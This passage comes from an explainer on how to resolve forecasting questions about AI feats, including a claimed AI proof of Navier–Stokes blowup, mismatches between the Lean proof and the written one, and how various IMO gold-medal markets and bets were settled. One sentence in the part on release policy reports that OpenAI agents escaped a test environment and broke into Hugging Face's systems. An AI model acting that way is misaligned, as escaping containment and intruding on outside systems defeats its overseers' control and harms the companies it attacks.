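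The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force confined to a limited region. The fluid's energy stays bounded, but its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) explains that this addresses the two versions of the official problem that allow an external force. The result leaves open whether a flow can break down without one. A question that says only "solves Navier–Stokes" should therefore follow the official wording, while one about unforced fluids should resolve "no" on this result.

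Outsiders have spent months studying the proof without access to the model. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but very hard to learn from. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the argument more readably, and they say they claim no original mathematics. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), followed in November.

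Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not follow the written proof. To control a given number of derivatives of one function, the written proof requires four more derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean result requires five more. The Lean proof therefore establishes a weaker estimate at that step, by a different argument.

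They also give a much simpler example of this. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original proof was still wrong.

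Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. The evidence therefore supports answering yes if the question is whether an AI system produced a proof of the forced case. If the question is whether the 166-page paper is correct, passing Lean's check isn't enough, and the resolver should wait for a thorough review by specialists.

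OpenAI's account of the run is much harder to check. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company first had about 100 agents work on the related Euler equations for some 50 hours. It then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours on the Lean version. These stages total 155 hours, but OpenAI also said the work ran from 1 to 6 September, which is at most 144 hours. The stages may have overlapped, or some of the figures may be rough, and outsiders would need timestamped logs to find out which.

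The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That would cost $1.3 million at $10 per million tokens, or $10.4 million at the $80 rate ARC Prize used for o3. An unreleased model has no retail price, so a question with a dollar limit can't be resolved from the token count alone.

The claim of autonomy is also disputed. OpenAI said it started the project after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. According to Infobae, the two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Lean can't show where the main idea came from, so a judge would need the instructions that OpenAI's staff gave and the record of the agents' 2.7 million messages.

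On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle &amp; fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released. Outsiders therefore cannot always check a result from the published paper alone.

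Outsiders took much less time to confirm another result that Alpöge released the same day. Working with an internal version of Claude, he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They needed the file to do this, but not access to the model. However, the only evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own account, which says that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. On that account, the proof can't count as the work of an AI alone.

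### Should a question require public release?

Public release lets people test a system on problems its developer didn't choose. They can count the failures, pay the actual price and see whether the model does anything else well. Public release also prevents a company from getting credit for an ability that customers never receive. Headlines in December 2024 reported that o3 could solve three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but the version released in April 2025 solved fewer.

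The drawback of this requirement is that the date of an achievement depends on when a company decides to sell the model. An AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, and the IMO confirmed the result. If a question required open weights, the earliest date on the evidence here would be November 2025, when DeepSeek released its model, and only if DeepSeek's own score counted. If it required access for DeepMind's subscribers, the date would be February 2026. DeepMind's mathematical progress in those seven months explains only part of the delay, since the company already had a gold-level model and was selling a faster, weaker one.

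Safety concerns can also delay a release. ETV Bharat reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. After such an incident, a developer may have good reason to hold back a model that is excellent at mathematics. A forecaster predicting mathematical ability would then be scored on the company's security decisions. A prize for the first public model could also reward the developer with the lowest standards.

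I don't think a question about an open mathematical problem should require the model's release, because outsiders can check the proof without the model. Published output isn't enough to check a claim about reliability, cost or autonomy. For such a claim, the drafter could require an independent tester to run the same version on new problems within six months of the announcement. If the test succeeds, the question could resolve to the date of the original feat. The developer would have to preserve that version and identify it by a hash of its weights, so that nobody could substitute a later model with the same name.

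If the forecaster cares about what customers can do, the question should require public release. The drafter should say whether access for selected researchers counts, and whether the version on sale must itself achieve the score. Google's August 2025 release would not have met that last requirement.

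## Reaching a ruling on a disputed claim

Several forecasting questions about an AI winning olympiad gold were still open when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their scores of 35 in July 2025. One question resolved yes because of those two results, while yes shares on another ended up worth a tenth of a cent. The outcomes differed because of the conditions each question's author included or left out.

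### Five questions about one medal

The IMO Grand Challenge, which dates from 2019, is the oldest of the five. Its goal is an AI that would earn gold if it were a human contestant. Problems and proofs are written in Lean, which must be able to check each proof within ten minutes. The AI has 4.5 hours for each paper, unlimited hardware and no internet access. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest. It gets no partial credit. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, so the AI would need five to reach a gold cut-off of 29, as in 2024 and 2026.

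The organisers called these rules "only a preliminary proposal". Kevin Buzzard, who was on the committee, wrote in January 2023 that as far as he knew it was not active. His comment is in *Current status?* (2020), a thread on Lean Zulip, the forum for Lean users. No winner is on record. On the day of DeepMind's 2025 announcement, Eric Wieser wrote in Lean Zulip's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025) that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the Challenge's presumed conditions.

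The second question is a bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. Christiano separately gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually Problem 6. OpenAI and DeepMind both failed to solve Problem 6 in 2025, so their results were consistent with his low forecast.

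Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a market on the bet. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The market stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, and at 93% by the time people were discussing OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that it had resolved yes, "with Paul confirming".

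A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, required a gold-level score on the 2025 problems within the students' time limits. It allowed proofs in prose or Lean and any amount of hardware, but the AI could not use the internet or see the problems beforehand. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August 2025. The market traded at 38% on 9 July. Its final ruling is unconfirmed, but news agencies reported both golds well before the deadline, so it should resolve to yes under its rules if the resolver believes the companies' statements about time.

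Traders on Polymarket bet real money on whether any AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of 2025. The market's resolution sources were the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. Struct, a site that tracks such markets, shows about $1 million in trading by 929 traders, with the latest listed trades at 0.1 cents for yes and 99.9 cents for no. These prices are strong evidence that the market resolved to no, but they are not the formal ruling. Neither source could easily have produced a yes in 2025, because the Grand Challenge had no active committee and the AIMO Prize reserves its $5 million grand prize for a model that enters a competition it has approved and follows its rules on public sharing.

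The fifth question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, had only 15 forecasters, whose median date was 21 November 2025. Its resolution is also unconfirmed. A version with an earlier deadline, Metaculus' *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, required gold before October 2024 and resolved no. Forecasters had given a 10% chance of yes.

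| Question | Conditions besides gold | Who or what settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean, 4.5 hours per paper, no internet, open source before the contest | A committee, inactive by 2023 | No winner on record |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | AI built before the contest, 4.5 hours per paper | Either man's acknowledgement, for the Manifold market | Yes, according to a commenter |
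| Second Manifold market | 4.5 hours per paper, no internet, reported by 20 August 2025 | The market's author | Unconfirmed; the rules point to yes |
| Polymarket, 2025 | None stated directly | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Apparently no |
| Metaculus | Publicly available language model | Metaculus | Unconfirmed |

"Publicly available" needs a definition. A similar Manifold question, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*, requires that the public be able to query the model, but allows private weights and any scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro inside Huang and Yang's checking loop would qualify, provided their proofs are correct.

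A stricter question, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved no on 29 July 2025, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was public before the contest. A resolver could reasonably have rejected Huang and Yang's result at that point because their first version used hints for two problems and no olympiad official had marked the proofs.

### Checking four claims against the conditions

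The next table covers DeepMind's 2024 result and three results from 2025. "Unverifiable" means outsiders have at most the developer's own statement. Availability is listed as it stood when each result was announced.

| Condition | Question that sets it | DeepMind 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | DeepMind 2025 | Seed-Prover 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score | All five | Not met | Met, according to graders OpenAI chose | Met | Not met by the deadline |
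| 4.5 hours per paper | Grand Challenge, bet, second Manifold market | Not met | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Not met |
| No changes after seeing the problems | Bet | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| No internet | Grand Challenge, second Manifold market | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| Formal statement and formal proof | Grand Challenge | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
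| Open source before the contest | Grand Challenge | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Publicly available model | Metaculus | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Winner according to a named source | Polymarket | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

DeepMind's 2024 score and Seed-Prover's official 30 points are too low to pass any of the questions. Strictly, the 2024 result also fails the Grand Challenge's language condition, because its geometry solution was not in Lean.

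OpenAI's and DeepMind's 2025 results clearly fail the Grand Challenge, and neither of Polymarket's named sources declared them winners. The ruling on the bet and the second Manifold market depends entirely on the cells marked "unverifiable". It is yes if the resolver accepts the companies' statements and no if the resolver insists on logs.

The table covers only written conditions. A question's text may also neither impose a condition nor waive it. For example, the word "etc." in the bet could mean that the AI had to follow all the Grand Challenge's rules, including those on Lean and open source, or only the ones about time and resources.

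### Following the letter

A resolver can refuse to add anything to the question's text, because all traders can read the question but some may never read the comments or know the author. When someone in the July 2025 thread on Lean Zulip suggested relaxing the Grand Challenge's rules because of DeepMind's result, another participant objected that you can't waive agreed criteria after the event. Had the rules been relaxed, anyone who had predicted that no open-source system would win gold in time would have lost for a reason that wasn't in the original rules.

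Polymarket's question shows a drawback of this approach. A trader who read only its first sentence would have expected it to resolve yes after July 2025. The text said the question would resolve yes if either source showed that an AI had won, and it didn't rule out other evidence. But because it named the two bodies as "the resolution source", a resolver had little room to use the IMO's own confirmation. The price suggests that traders came to the same conclusion.

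The wording had probably affected prices before the contest too. In the comments on the second Manifold market, one trader noted that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about an open-source AI. If so, much of the gap came from the different conditions for resolving the markets, and a journalist who quoted both numbers as forecasts of the same event would have misled readers.

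Polymarket kept the wording and both sources for 2026. According to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, the yes price was 78 cents in April 2026, with only about $2,600 of orders on offer. A resolver who follows the reading that apparently prevailed in 2025 can't accept the perfect scores Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026, because neither named source has declared either company a winner. Some buyers may have expected the AIMO Prize to declare another system a winner, but others may have relied on the market's title alone.

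### Following the purpose

Another approach is to ask what the question's author wanted to find out. This can keep a question usable after its details become outdated, but people may disagree about the purpose. In the same thread, one participant argued that the Grand Challenge's rules existed to make the result verifiable and reproducible. Since the IMO had checked DeepMind's proofs, he thought the committee might drop the requirement for Lean. Buzzard replied that the intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

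Daniel Selsam, who created the Challenge, had taken a different view four years earlier in Lean Zulip's *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021). He wrote that if a team won by reading and writing natural language, he would bet on the committee accepting the win. He also expected that the open-source rule might have to change, for example if the winner depended on an organisation's only billion-dollar model.

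Two people closely involved in the Challenge gave conflicting accounts of it, and neither could settle the matter alone because the Challenge had little formal structure. In Lean Zulip's *Team* (2019), Selsam had described the names on the Challenge's website as just a list of people who thought it was a productive challenge and would help develop the rules.

A rule's purpose is a better guide when the question's creator explains it before there is a result. The second Manifold market's creator told traders that he didn't require an open model because most models were closed, so the rule would exclude most candidates. He also said that DeepMind's 2024 system should have counted in a similar question about silver, if it had met the time limit. That system consisted of two programs, so a resolver could infer that he didn't mind combinations. When a trader asked about this, the answer was that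 any AI system counts.

### Importing the contest's rules

If a question mentions an olympiad gold but no time limit, the resolver could apply the students' limit of 4.5 hours per paper. One argument for this is that "gold" gets its meaning from a contest with those limits. Another is that the resolver can then rely on published rules instead of personal opinion.

Some of the contest's rules would exclude every machine. The 2015 IMO regulations set an age limit and required contestants to belong to a national team and normally to be citizens or residents of the country that selected them. A resolver who applied the whole rulebook could never rule yes, so the resolver needs a principle for choosing which rules to apply. The most workable principle is to apply the rules that affect how hard it is to earn points, such as the time limit and the ban on outside help, and leave out those about who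 may enter.

The contest lets students hand in one solution per problem, which limits what the markers receive but doesn't determine how many drafts a machine may write. A trader on the second Manifold market hoped that each AI would get only one submission. Another replied that a system using Lean could make a billion attempts, because Lean would reject the incorrect ones. That trader expected only one submission in practice for prose proofs, since nobody would grade ten versions.

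### Asking the parties

The two people who make a private bet can say what they meant by its terms. Christiano did this before the 2025 contest, in a long comment on the Manifold market. He allowed prose as well as formal proofs, so his "etc." did not include the requirement to use Lean. The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to submit one per problem. A human could formalize the problem if the translation gave no meaningful help, but the AI itself had to find any answer the problem required.

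Traders had been interpreting the same sentence differently. In comments on Manifold, one trader thought a new OpenAI model should count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano settled the dispute by saying he would judge only the 2025 olympiad.

The parties may not have the same event in mind, though. Christiano was predicting an AI built before the July contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. If nobody had reached gold in July and DeepSeek's November model had been the first to do it, Yudkowsky could have claimed victory. Christiano said that in such a case they "just weren't predicting the same event", and that he would have put the chance of gold by the later deadline at about 10%.

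The market would probably have resolved yes even if Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed, because an acknowledgement from either man was enough. Its creator told traders on Manifold that he would first wait for the two to confer, but that a disagreement would still mean yes. Yudkowsky, who benefited from a yes, could therefore bring one about himself. According to a comment on Manifold, one trader stayed out because the market depended on whether "two random people" found the test fair. In the end Christiano reportedly confirmed the result himself, which is much better evidence than a claim from Yudkowsky because Christiano lost by conceding.

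### Annulling the question

Annulment cancels the trades, so nobody wins or loses. On 9 December 2024, Manifold resolved as "N/A" a parallel sweepstakes version of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market that offered prizes instead of play money. According to the explanation posted on Manifold, the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market" and the site had converted the question in haste.

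The play-money version continued with the same text and eventually resolved yes. Treating the two versions differently was defensible, because people can reasonably expect tighter wording when they might win or lose something of value. The annulment was also well timed, because seven months before the contest nobody knew which side it would help.

Once the result is known, the losing side has an incentive to call the wording vague. Annulling the question denies a reward to anyone who read the conditions carefully and bet on what they required. In a research tournament, it also removes a data point, and if resolvers tend to annul questions with surprising results, the remaining record makes forecasters look better than they are.

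Christiano's comment offers a compromise for cases where the claim to gold isn't defensible but there is significant uncertainty about how the olympiad would have marked an AI's proofs. He would resolve the question to his own probability that the proofs deserved gold. On a platform that allows this, a ruling of 70% pays yes shares 70% of their full value. This is a fair way to handle a borderline proof, but it works badly for an ambiguous sentence, because there is no fact for the 70% to estimate.

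### Who has to prove a condition

Sometimes the text is clear but the evidence is missing. In 2023, Joseph Myers suggested a way to prevent some of these cases, in the Lean Zulip thread where Buzzard described the inactive committee. Entrants would finish coding and training before the contest and publicly announce their participation. The marking criteria would be public and as objective as possible, and outsiders would agree on the formal statements in advance. Under each condition, the developer or the organisers would have to create evidence before anyone knew the score.

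Without such arrangements, the resolver needs a default for each gap. Christiano published his on Manifold, and they put the burden on different sides:

- **Running time:** if a company didn't say how long its system ran, he would ask. If he got no answer and the system seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume it took longer than 4.5 hours.
- **Changes to the system:** he would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made the attempt within a week of the olympiad and nothing clearly suggested a change after a failure. With a longer delay, he would become less trusting.
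- **Marking:** he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

If a company gave times for individual problems but didn't say how long it had spent on the unsolved ones, he would also assume that it had divided the available time equally. Suppose the system solves Problem 4 almost immediately. That leaves 4.5 hours for Problems 5 and 6, or 2 hours and 15 minutes each. A solution to Problem 5 that took three hours wouldn't count unless the system had an explicit method for dividing its time differently.

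Christiano wouldn't let one company make a hundred 4.5-hour runs and report the best, but he would let a system split its hardware between a hundred approaches as long as it chose between them automatically.

OpenAI and DeepMind both pass under these rules. In the thread Willison reproduced, OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. DeepMind also claimed it met the time limit. The companies announced their results three and five days after the second exam paper, within the week for which Christiano was prepared to trust them. If OpenAI had said nothing about running time, he would probably have had to reject the same proofs.

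It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the side claiming success, because the developer has the logs. If missing evidence counted in the developer's favour, a company could improve its chances by disclosing less. But this default can hurt traders who bought yes shares, since they can't force a company to publish anything. When asked about a gold medal result with undisclosed methods, the creator of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market told traders on Manifold that it might be best to wait for more information. Waiting protects yes holders from a hasty no, but it needs a time limit because their stakes are tied up in the meantime.

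A specific public statement from the developer should normally be enough to settle a claim if the question doesn't ask for independent evidence. A false statement about running time would be a serious matter for a company, and employees who knew the truth could expose it. A vague phrase such as "under contest conditions" deserves less weight, because the company can later say it meant something else.

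### What a ruling does to a forecaster's record

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Christiano's forecast of 8% scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 if the answer is yes and (0.08 − 0)² = 0.006 if it is no. A yes would add as much to his total Brier score as 132 questions on which he says 8% and the answer is no.

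| Forecast of an olympiad gold | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he also scores worse than someone who says 50%. He gave yes twice the probability that Christiano did but still thought it unlikely. A bet only compares two people, so winning one doesn't show that a forecast was good.

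Christiano measured the stake in bits instead. Each doubling of the ratio between the probabilities two people gave to the actual outcome is worth one bit. If the ruling is yes, the ratio is 16 to 8, so Yudkowsky gains one bit. If it is no, the ratio is 92 to 84, or about 1.1, so Christiano gains only about an eighth of a bit. A wrong yes would therefore have distorted their records far more than a wrong no.

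Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, with "transformative" meaning an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. He planned a somewhat smaller increase if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That fits what happened in 2025, so even an undisputed ruling that an AI won gold would support only the smaller increase.

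The last two rows of the table come from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). FRI's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts AI as having reached "gold-level performance" in July 2025, but describes the forecasts as being about the year when AI "will win a gold medal". FRI therefore accepted a score in place of a medal. The post doesn't give the question's requirements on time, formal proof or public release.

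FRI's ruling that the July results counted made both groups' records on AI worse. Across four questions about AI progress, including the olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. If FRI had ruled that the July results didn't count, the olympiad question would presumably have stayed open. On the other three questions, which are about scores on language-model benchmarks, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. Superforecasters therefore underestimated AI progress more than experts did, with or without the olympiad question.

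The AI questions did not make experts more accurate than superforecasters overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts were further off on some questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

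### An order of work for the resolver

1. **Save the question as it stood before the claim**, with every edit and every clarification by its author. The Christiano–Yudkowsky market's title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024, the day DeepMind announced its silver-level score.
2. **Check that any named source still operates and could declare a winner.** If it can't, tell traders at once, preferably before there is a result to argue about.
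3. **Mark each stated condition met, not met or unverifiable**, starting with the easiest to check. A single "not met" is enough to reject the claim.
4. **Ask the developer about the unverifiable conditions in public, and set a deadline.** Accept a specific answer unless the question requires independent evidence. If no answer comes, treat the condition as not met.
5. **Fill gaps in the wording from what the author said before the result.** If the author said nothing, use the question's evident purpose, then the contest rules that affect how hard it is to score.
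6. **Annul only if two readings are still equally reasonable**, and apply the same standard whether the result was expected or surprising.
7. **Publish the reasons with the ruling**, including which company statements it relies on and whether it would change if one of them proved false.
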